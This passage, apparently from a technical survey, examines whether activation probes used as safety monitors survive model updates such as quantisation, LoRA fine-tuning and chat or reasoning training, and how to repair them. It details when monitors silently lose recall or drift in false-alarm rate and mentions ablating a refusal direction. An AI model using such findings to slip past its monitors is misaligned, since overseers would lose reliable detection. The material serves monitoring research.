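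The other limit is that the model's behaviour can change even when the probe is stable. For example, a probe can still detect harmfulness in the prompt while the model gets worse at refusing. Varshney cites work by Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantisation cut refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points. Bhandari and Wade saw Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fall from 0.545 to 0.365 under NF4.

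### Which probes break

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
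| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of the cells in each row come from quantised models, which had very few large drops, so the rates understate the effect of fine-tuning. Duan's totals allow a rough separation of the two effects. Only 16 of the 768 large drops came from quantisation, and none of those were in high-stakes probes. The rate of large drops after fine-tuning alone is therefore 82–86% for personal information, 50–54% for harmfulness, 31% for high-stakes and 8–12% for refusal-compliance. Personal information also accounts for 179 of the 231 failures.

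Duan describes this as a sevenfold spread in fragility. Part of that spread comes from the AUC scale, which is compressed near 1.0. Converting the medians to class separation (d′) gives a fall of about 0.46 for personal information, 0.36 for high-stakes, 0.29 for refusal-compliance and 0.27 for harmfulness. This calculation is rough because it combines separate medians and assumes bell-shaped scores. Personal information still falls the most, but less than twice as much as harmfulness, and refusal-compliance no longer stands out. Its probes started so close to perfect that they could lose a fair amount of separation without losing 0.05 of AUC.

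High-stakes and harmfulness probes also lost more recall at a 1% false-positive rate than personal-information probes did. A harmfulness probe with a median AUC loss of only 0.024 caught ten percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts. These recall figures are coarse because each test set has at most about 150 negatives. A 1% rate therefore allows at most one false alarm, and none for refusal-compliance, whose test set has about 75 safe prompts.

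It is unclear why personal-information probes do worst. Duan points out that two of the seven fine-tuning updates, the privacy adapter and its merged copy, directly retrained how the model handles personal information. That can't be the main reason, because in the later repair test these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including safety training as well as the privacy adapter. Duan also suggests, though nobody has tested it, that a narrow, surface-level feature may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning easily displaces.

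### Whether the signal moved or disappeared

A frozen probe can fail because the update erased the information it used or because the update changed how the activations encode that information. If an update multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix M, the old weights w give wrong scores, but the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw reproduce the old scores exactly, and a probe retrained on the new activations can find those weights. If the update had erased the information, no weights could recover the old scores.

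Duan retrained probes in 42 cells and measured how much of the loss they recovered:

recovery = (AUC of retrained probe − AUC of frozen probe) / (original AUC − AUC of frozen probe)

The median was 0.981. If a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, this would bring a retrained one back to about 0.948. In a typical cell, then, a linear probe can still separate the two classes almost as well after the update as before. This is good evidence against erasure, although 42 cells is a small sample and the median doesn't show the worst cases. It is weaker evidence that the same internal feature moved, since a retrained probe could use a different cue that also predicts the label.

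Three further checks deal with possible flaws in the benchmark:

- **Merged against runtime adapters.** The median difference in AUC between matched cells was zero, and nearly the same probes failed in both. The damage therefore comes from the learned weights and doesn't depend on how the developer serves them. It also means that the merged cells are close to a second copy of the LoRA cells, and they add little evidence of their own.
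- **Adapter seeds.** Duan trained the safety adapter three times from different seeds. The median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024. No single bad training run explains the losses, but the variation isn't trivial next to a typical loss of 0.037.
- **Response-side probes.** In 12 cells Duan tested probes that read the response. They lost 0.082, against 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. If this holds more widely, the main benchmark, which reads only prompts, understates the problem for monitors of model output.

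### A partial replication

Bakker and Louizos repeated the refusal-compliance test on Qwen2.5-7B and on Qwen2.5-3B, which Duan hadn't used. They trained probes on the same six layers as Duan, using 315 XSTest prompts, and tested them on the other 135. They trained the adapters on 256 or 512 examples from the BeaverTails dataset, half ordinary answers to safe requests and half short refusals of unsafe ones.

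They also tested *anchored* probes, which receive an input's angular distances to a fixed set of example prompts instead of the raw activation. The local version computes these distances from one layer's activations, and the global version computes them from the activations of all six layers joined into one vector. The table gives the average change in AUC in points, where one point is 0.01. The standard and local columns are averages over six single-layer probes.

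| Model | Update | Standard | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | INT8 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NF4 | −3.6 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA, 512 | −8.0 | −3.6 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA, 256 | −9.3 | −4.2 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA, 512 | −9.8 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INT8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
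| Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, 256 | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, 512 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA, 256 | −4.8 | −0.1 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA, 512 | −5.8 | −1.2 | −7.5 |

The evidence supports the contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning. On the 7B model, quantisation lowered a standard probe's score by at most 0.3 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by about 5 to 8. Quantisation did more harm on the 3B model, but mostly at a single layer.

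Two of Duan's narrower findings don't hold up as well. With the same training data, QLoRA did more damage than LoRA in two of the four comparisons and less in the other two, so it has no clear disadvantage here. Refusal-compliance, the most stable property in Duan's benchmark, lost 5 to 10 points. The two sets of results are partly compatible because Bakker and Louizos report averages and Duan reports medians. One layer that fails badly lowers an average over six layers but barely changes the median. I still consider the stability of refusal-compliance unproven.

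The global anchored probes did far better than the standard ones, losing at most 1.2 points on the 7B model. The anchors may not be the reason, because the local anchored probes also use them and did worse than standard probes in all four settings on the fine-tuned 7B model. The global probe also uses six layers at once, while each standard probe uses one and the standard average includes the weak layers. The update test doesn't include a standard probe on the same six joined layers, so it can't show whether the anchors or the joined layers explain the difference.

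The benefit on the 3B model also depends on using the angles themselves. When Bakker and Louizos used their cosines instead, the global probe's loss on that model rose from 3–4 points to 6–8. Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model did not reliably help. For the two 3B models fine-tuned on 512 examples, it raised the loss from 3.3 to 5.8 points under QLoRA and from 3.6 to 6.5 under LoRA.

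### How far a small adapter moves the scores

Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters on the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 and found much smaller falls in AUC. The median over nine runs was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. They say they can't explain the difference, since the models, data and tasks all differ.

Differences in probe design may be part of the explanation. Shire and Kim averaged activations over the whole prompt, chose the best layer, and tuned the penalty on large weights, settling on a strong one. Duan used a single token and included all six layers. In Shire and Kim's tests on released model updates, the largest fall in AUC at any layer was 0.106 with the tuned penalty and 0.157 with the software's weaker default. Builders may therefore be able to make a probe more robust before any update, but no study has varied these choices one at a time on the same adapters.

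The false-positive rate missed its target even though AUC fell only slightly. Shire and Kim compared training on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, with training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They set the threshold for 1% false positives on the old model. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at a typical layer was off target by a factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca and about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF.

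The score identity shows where this difference comes from. The average change in the benign scores is the length of the average activation shift, times the cosine of its angle to the probe's weights, times the length of the weights. At the selected layer, the measurements were:

| Training data | Steps | Length of shift | Cosine with probe direction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 |
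| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | +0.0408 | +2.09 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.0014 | −0.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | +0.0352 | +0.78 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.0030 | −0.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | +0.0460 | +1.16 |

Safety training moved the activations less than twice as far as general training did, but it moved them 24 to 56 times as far along the probe's direction. Its shift was still almost perpendicular to that direction, with a cosine of 0.04 (an angle of 88°). A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of 0.012. The shift's positive cosine means that benign prompts moved towards the harmful side. Shire and Kim call this an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause, and each row comes from a single training run.

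More training didn't cause more damage. The thresholds were furthest off after only 25 steps (about 400 examples), and Bakker and Louizos saw no consistent difference between 256 and 512 examples. A developer therefore can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe for the probe.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Testing every probe after every update takes labelled data and compute, so Duan tried to predict the change in AUC beforehand. The predictor uses only information available before the updated model is evaluated, including the property, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric features such as the distance between the class means and the length of the weight vector. Duan tried several standard learning methods, including random forests and gradient boosting.

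A simple table of average losses can do quite well at this task. If personal-information probes usually break under LoRA, the average loss for that combination is a useful prediction. Duan therefore compared the predictor with eight such tables, using Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predicted order of the losses matches the real order and equals 1 when they are the same. Each test left one group out of the training data, and Duan required the predictor to beat the best table by 0.05.

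| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One type of update | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

The predictor passed three of the four tests, more than the two Duan had required. It failed the test on a new model, which is a common case in practice. Because the benchmark has only two models, that test trains the predictor on one and evaluates it on the other.

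The margins probably overstate the predictor's advantage. Duan picked the best combination of learning method and feature set for each test, which gave the predictor more chances to do well by luck than the eight lookup tables had, and luck matters for a margin as small as 0.053. The largest margin has a different problem. When Duan left out the LoRA updates, their merged copies, which had almost identical results, stayed in the training data, and vice versa. The predictor's features include what an adapter was trained to do, so it could match the copies, while a lookup table organised by update couldn't.

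The predictor still looks useful for deciding what to check first. When Duan could recheck 30% of the cells, following the predictor's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends it only for setting priorities and says it must not replace measurement.

### Repairing the probe without labels

If an update moves the signal, it may be possible to move it back. Duan realigned the new activations with a linear map A, fitted separately for each model, update and layer on unlabelled prompts outside the test data. The frozen probe then scored Az_new instead of z_new.

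Duan tested this on 216 cells, covering four properties and three updates. In 105 of them the probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111: 51 for personal information, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance. No cell needed any of the costlier repairs on Duan's list, which were recalibrating the scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, and retraining the probe in full. (Recalibration was never a serious competitor. The usual methods only shift or stretch the scores, which can't restore a lost ranking.)

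The count of 111 out of 111 is less impressive than it looks, because Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost AUC or leaves AUC above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 is already above 0.70, so a map that lowered it further, to 0.72, would still count as a repair.

Such cells are common. In the main benchmark, 537 of the 768 probes with a large drop (70%) hadn't failed, so they met the second condition before any repair. For refusal-compliance, every probe with a large drop did. If the repair test has similar proportions, the rule could reject a bad map in only about a third of the cells.

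The AUCs are much better evidence. Realignment brought personal-information probes back to 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 originally, and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951. In both cases it recovered at least 92% of the loss, far more than the rule requires. These two properties make up 78 of the 111 cells, and Duan gives no matching figures for the other 33. The reported values are for the "best" label-free repair, so they are slightly too high if Duan chose it using test labels.

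Duan ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random orthogonal matrix, and the other fitted the map on shuffled pairs, matching each new activation with the old activation of a different text. Both made the probes considerably worse, so the repair depends on pairing old and new activations of the same text. The repair also strengthens the case that the signal moved, because the probe keeps its old weights and gets no new labels, and therefore can't learn a new cue.

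Realignment can restore the ranking and still leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim repeated Duan's realignment on their nine LoRA runs. Duan doesn't name the fitting method, so they tried two kinds of map. With ridge regression, which can stretch and mix coordinates under a penalty, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine runs. With an orthogonal map, which can only rotate or reflect, it was off by that much in three.

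A simpler step corrected the false-positive rate in their tests on released updates. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold using the new scores, which brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases. The share of harmful prompts caught at that rate still depends on the updated model. When Mistral-7B changed from its base to its chat model, that share fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset.

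## Base models turned into chat and reasoning models

In tests so far, frozen probes have mostly kept working after a base model was turned into a chat or reasoning model, even though this takes far more training than the few hundred examples used for some of the adapters that damaged frozen probes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests and applied them unchanged to the chat and reasoning models built from those base models. The class direction turned by 17° to 35°, but AUC barely fell and often rose.

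### Four base models, eight successors

The base models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors, a chat model from its own developer and a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, fine-tuning each base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning.

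Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, the dataset behind Duan's refusal-compliance property. It has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and the safe ones often share alarming words with the unsafe ones, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each pairing safe prompts with their unsafe counterparts, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, so the training data never included the type of prompt being tested. This makes the test harder, which is probably one reason AUC starts at 0.88 to 0.93 here and at 0.99 in Duan's benchmark.

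Each probe is a logistic regression on the average vector of the last eight tokens, at a layer chosen using only the training groups. All models received the prompts as raw text, without a chat template.

For a second test, Tsatsos trained each probe on all of XSTest and ran it on prompts from other sources. These were 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from the benchmark OR-Bench, plus 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

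### Accuracy after the update

The table gives AUC for the probe on its own base model, for the same probe frozen and applied to the successor, and for a probe retrained on the successor. The OR-Bench columns compare toxic prompts with benign ones that sound harmful.

| Base model and successor | XSTest: base | Frozen | Retrained | OR-Bench: base | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
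| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.747 | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.702 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
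| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.871 |

The frozen probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The largest loss, 0.015, is well below the 0.05 that Duan counts as a large drop. A loss of a few points on XSTest is still possible, since the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to −0.045. Tsatsos also warns that these intervals are too narrow, because any two of the eight test rounds share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four model families and two datasets is better evidence than any single interval.

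A frozen probe can keep its old AUC and still do worse than a retrained one. On XSTest the retrained probe had a higher AUC in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The gap is wider for two chat models on OR-Bench. On Llama's chat model the frozen probe improved from 0.669 to 0.693, but a retrained probe reached 0.752. The frozen probe therefore retained 77% of the retrained probe's AUC above 0.5 (0.193/0.252), and for the Qwen2.5-14B chat model it retained 81%. An owner who checks only for losses would miss that retraining could raise AUC by about 0.06.

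In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone. AUC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had hardly changed either, so the result doesn't show whether a probe survives larger changes.

### What a 35° rotation should cost

Tsatsos measured rotation as the angle between the class directions of the base model and its successor. He first divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, because otherwise a few very large coordinates dominate the result. Without this scaling, the cosine in one family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out.

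A simple model predicts how much a given angle θ should cost. Suppose each class forms a round Gaussian cloud with spread σ in every direction, and the successor's class means lie d′σ apart. A probe that follows the successor's class direction gets the full separation d′. A frozen probe at an angle θ to it registers only the projection of that distance, d′σ cos θ, while the spread it registers is still σ. It therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation. Converting to AUC gives

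AUC of frozen probe = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(AUC of retrained probe))

For the distilled Llama model, the retrained probe's AUC is 0.930 and the angle is 35.1°. Φ⁻¹(0.930) is 1.476, cos 35.1° is 0.818, their product is 1.207, and Φ(1.207) is 0.886. The frozen probe actually scored 0.897. The same calculation for every successor, using the average XSTest figures, gives:

| Base model | Distilled: angle | Predicted AUC | Observed | Chat: angle | Predicted AUC | Observed |
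|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.833 | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.886 | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.889 | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.943 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.932 | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.940 | 0.938 |

The frozen probes kept more of the separation than predicted in all four distilled models, while results for the chat models fell both above and below the prediction. Tsatsos's fold-by-fold analysis found that the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the distilled models, against a predicted 82% to 86%. This is weak evidence because there are only four families (p = 0.035), and he calls it exploratory.

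The cosine rule gives the frozen probe's separation as a share of a retrained probe's, so the share can fall even when the frozen probe has lost nothing since the update. Suppose the base model's class means differ by one unit along the probe's weights w, and the update adds a difference of 0.7 units at right angles to w. The class direction turns by arctan(0.7), or 35°. The frozen probe still works as well as before, because its score depends only on position along w, where the means still differ by one unit. A retrained probe can also use the added difference, and in round clouds its separation grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.7²) = 1.22. The frozen probe's share is therefore 1/1.22 = 82%, which is cos 35°.

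Real embeddings of texts in the same class don't vary equally in every direction. If they vary twice as much along the new component as along w, the component helps a retrained probe much less, and the frozen probe's share rises to 94%. Something like this may be happening in the distilled models, and Tsatsos suggests that part of their rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weights.

The angle is in any case a poor warning sign. The five rotations above 30°, four from distillation and one from chat training, came with AUC changes of −0.011 to +0.010. The two smallest, both about 17°, came with +0.027 and +0.006. (The noise that Sahoo and colleagues added at σ = 0.02 turned individual embeddings by a similar angle, 31°, and they reported an AUC near chance.)

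The rotation isn't specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. After distillation, most turned about as far as the safety direction, and the prompt-length direction turned further in every family.

### What the probes detect

A probe that responds only to alarming words might survive an update easily, because the words don't change. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one counts sequences of three to five characters and reaches an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base-model probes score 0.15 to 0.20 higher in every test group of every family, so on this dataset they use more than spelling.

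The probes' advantage is smaller on OR-Bench, where the text classifier scores 0.640. The probes score 0.20 higher on Qwen2.5-32B but only 0.03 higher on Llama-3.1-8B, where the uncertainty intervals overlap. The OR-Bench result for Llama is therefore mostly evidence that a weak probe was still weak after the model update.

False alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from the AUCs. At the default threshold of zero, the probes flag 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flag 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, and the same probes flag 38% to 68% of these prompts on the distilled models. This fits the tests by Shire and Kim, where false-alarm rates often shifted while AUC barely changed.

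Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. This is an input shift, but the figures probably exaggerate it, because Tsatsos likely set the threshold on the same 450 prompts that trained the probes. A probe gives its training prompts much more extreme scores than new ones, so a threshold set on them would be too high for new prompts. A threshold of zero catches far more of the toxic prompts, so the 90% threshold must be well above zero. But if scores are bell-shaped, a probe with an AUC near 0.9 catches only about 80% to 85% of new unsafe prompts at zero, and would need a threshold below zero to catch 90%.

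### Truthfulness, refusal and refused knowledge

Probes that tell true statements from false ones also transfer. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained mean-difference probes for this task, using statements such as which country a city is in. They tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B (the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and the finished chat model), along with Mistral-7B v0.3 and its chat model. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

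On the post-trained models, the base-model probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below that of the model's own probe to 4.7 points above it, and was higher in 12 of 18 comparisons. The model's own probe therefore doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy in this test, probably because mean-difference probes aren't optimised for accuracy and the test topic is new to both probes.

Refusal gave a different result, with the base model's direction having little effect on the Llama chat model. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and used it to steer the model. Removing this direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%,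 but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. The base model's direction had a larger effect on the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, making it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

Du and colleagues didn't test whether the base model's refusal direction still classifies prompts in the chat model, so their result doesn't show that a harmfulness probe would fail. It therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Tsatsos, even though both studies compute a direction from harmful and harmless prompts. Steering with a direction works only if later layers respond to it, whereas a probe only needs the two classes to differ along it. If two classes are 6 standard deviations apart, they are still 1.8 apart along a direction with a cosine of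 0.3 to the class direction, which gives an AUC of 0.90.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied information that chat models refuse to give, such as an estimate of a country's average IQ. Their probes predict a number instead of a class. They trained each probe on a base model's activations and answers, then applied it to the chat model's activations and compared its predictions with the chat model's answers under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass refusals. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B.

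For many attributes of countries and occupations, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They transferred less well for political figures and invented names, though probes trained on the chat model often did badly there too. A poor result is hard to interpret in this design because the target changes along with the activations. If the base and chat models give different estimates, the frozen probe will look wrong even if the update hasn't changed the activations.

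### Whether feature dictionaries transfer

A *sparse autoencoder*, or feature dictionary, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned set of features. If a dictionary trained on the base model still works on the chat model, the two models must share much of their internal representation. In an early test, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) replaced a middle layer's activations in Mistral-7B's chat model with a dictionary's reconstruction of them and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived. The base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, and the chat model's own dictionary preserved 99.01%.

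That measure is not a strict one. The base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2% for the chat dictionary. The dictionaries also failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differed an unusual amount between the base and chat versions, and on activation vectors of extreme length. These vectors occurred mostly at the start-of-text marker and newlines, and the main figures exclude them.

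In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at three depths in each of six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They separated the effects of changing the input and changing the model, which usually happen together, and found that the input mattered more. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations added about 5% to the unexplained variance, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

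A dictionary can transfer even though its features behave differently in the two models. Galichin and colleagues found that on the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. For Gemma-2-2B, they also listed the 64 features that respond most to harmful prompts in the base model and the 64 that respond most in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. Only steering with the chat model's features controlled refusal, which agrees with Du and colleagues.

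Reinforcement learning can also change which features are active. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the overlap with the base model's active features fell to 0.716 by the end of training, while the share of variance the dictionary left unexplained rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a probe will survive, because reconstruction error is averaged over all directions and the probe depends on a single direction.

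### Truth probes after training on invented documents

All the transfers so far start from a base model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, started from post-trained models, as Duan did. They fitted truth probes on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, froze the probes, and then trained a LoRA adapter on about 40,000 invented documents describing an AI system with a particular habit, such as promoting itself. They either trained the adapter directly on the post-trained model or trained it on the base model and then added it to the post-trained weights, which they call *grafting*.

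The table shows the frozen probe's AUC on true and false statements, averaged over four habits and many layers.

| Model | Prompt | Unmodified | Adapter trained directly | Grafted adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Statement alone | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chat format, no system prompt | 0.978 | 0.899 | 0.949 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Statement alone | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Chat format, no system prompt | 0.982 | 0.939 | 0.979 |

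The loss of 0.079 on Qwen3-14B would count as a large drop for Duan, and it came from an ordinary adapter. Adapter size made little difference. For one habit, raising the rank from 64 to 256 lowered AUC only from 0.835 to 0.813. How the documents were presented mattered more. When Nutter and colleagues put a marker at the start of each training document, so that the model could associate the content with the marker, AUC on Qwen3-14B in chat format stayed at 0.970.

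The probes scored perfectly on the unmodified models, as they did on their own training data, so these scores probably come from the statements the probes were trained on. On topics left out of training, the probes averaged 0.947 and 0.966 before any update.

A further test measured how well the frozen probe could tell real people, companies and objects from fictional or made-up ones. On Qwen3-14B, AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training and to 0.75 after grafting. Other measurements showed that the training had made the model treat made-up things as real, so even a working probe should separate them less well, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the probe broke. A probe for a model's beliefs can disagree with the labels because the beliefs have changed, a problem that doesn't arise when the labels describe the prompt.

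### Why small adapters did more damage

Tsatsos and Duan reach opposite conclusions about fine-tuning, but much of the difference comes from which properties they tested. Both used XSTest and found its probes fairly stable. About 93% of Duan's large drops came from the other three properties, which Tsatsos didn't test.

It can't be the whole explanation. In units of class separation, Duan's XSTest probes lost about 0.29 in the median case, while the largest XSTest loss in Tsatsos's study was about 0.09. Bakker and Louizos also found average losses of 5 to 10 AUC points on XSTest after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. For the same property, then, much lighter training did more harm. The two studies differ in several other ways:

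| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Chat model | Base model |
| Fine-tuning | Small adapters | Distillation or full chat training |
| Layers | Six, all included in the results | One, chosen on training prompts |
| Tokens | Final token | Average of the last eight |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Raw text |

**Layer choice** is probably a minor factor. Tsatsos also applied a mean-difference probe at every layer of every successor, and the worst loss was 0.030, so choosing a good layer didn't hide a large loss at another one. He didn't repeat this with logistic regression. No layer is safe under every update. Duan found the worst QLoRA damage in the middle layers, while in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* the features moved most near the output.

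Nobody has tested **token pooling** by comparing a single token with an average on the same update. Averaging should cancel some of the movement that differs from token to token. But Du and colleagues used a single token and their probes transferred well, so reading one token isn't enough to cause failure. The position of Duan's token may matter more. The final token of a chat-formatted prompt belongs to the template, and the model begins its answer from there. Fine-tuning on answers directly trains what the model computes at that token, which could make its embedding unusually unstable.

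**Prompt format** has had one partial test, which doesn't settle whether probes are more robust on plain statements or in chat format. In Nutter and colleagues' results, the same adapters lowered the AUC of Qwen3-14B's probe by 0.020 on plain statements and by 0.079 in chat format. But the plain statements started at an AUC of 1.000, where the scale is most compressed. Measured in units of class separation, the drop was larger on plain statements, at least 1.7 against about 1.0. This open question leaves a gap in Tsatsos's evidence, because his chat models never received prompts in the format they would have in use.

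The starting model and the training data may also matter. Grafting did less damage than direct training with the same documents, which suggests that adapters trained on a finished chat model disturb it more. But Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of two other model families in which updates to a post-trained model moved a fixed threshold less than updates to a base model. They also cite Das and Fioretto, whose probes lost accuracy in most layers when moved from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version. Shire and Kim tested the same pair of models at a single selected layer, and the false-alarm rate changed by less than a factor of two. Moving from a base model to a chat model is therefore not safe for every probe, and no study has yet tested Duan's four properties across that step to see which fail.

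## Retraining on new data or from a new random start

When a developer continues training an existing model, its embedding coordinates stay related to the old ones. Retraining from new random weights removes that relation unless the developer trains the new model to be compatible with the old one.

### Later checkpoints of the same run

Liu, Lun and colleagues, in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, followed probes through the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, two open models with public intermediate checkpoints. Given a question, each probe predicts whether the checkpoint will answer it correctly. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question from the checkpoint and used the share that were correct as the label. For AUC, a question counts as positive if that share is at least half. The AUCs below are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge,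 reasoning, mathematics and programming.

They tested two main designs, both nonlinear. The *submodel probe* is a small transformer that runs alongside the model. Each of its layers multiplies the model's activations at the matching layer by a learned matrix and adds the result to its own running state. The *LoRA probe* adds a low-rank adapter to the model's weights, runs the modified model on the question, and uses a linear layer to make its prediction from the last token.

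| Model and probe | Trained at step | AUC there | Tested at step | Frozen | Retrained | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, submodel | 200,000 | 0.764 | 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.771 | 89% |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoRA | 200,000 | 0.674 | 1,400,000 | 0.583 | 0.674 | 48% |
| Apertus 8B, submodel | 400,000 | 0.781 | 2,627,000 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 85% |

At OLMo's final checkpoint, the submodel probe from step 200,000 still reached 0.751, but the LoRA probe had fallen to 0.568. The submodel design gave a similar result on the larger OLMo 3 32B. At step 656,000, a probe from step 100,000 scored 0.747 and one from step 600,000 scored 0.757.

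Liu and colleagues explain the difference by what each probe depends on. The LoRA probe's adapter BA learned to correct particular weights W, so it becomes obsolete as pretraining changes them. The submodel probe depends only on activations, which they say evolve more smoothly. This is plausible because a mismatch in an early layer of the LoRA probe carries through to all later ones, while the submodel probe receives the model's unmodified activations at every layer. But nobody has tested this explanation directly.

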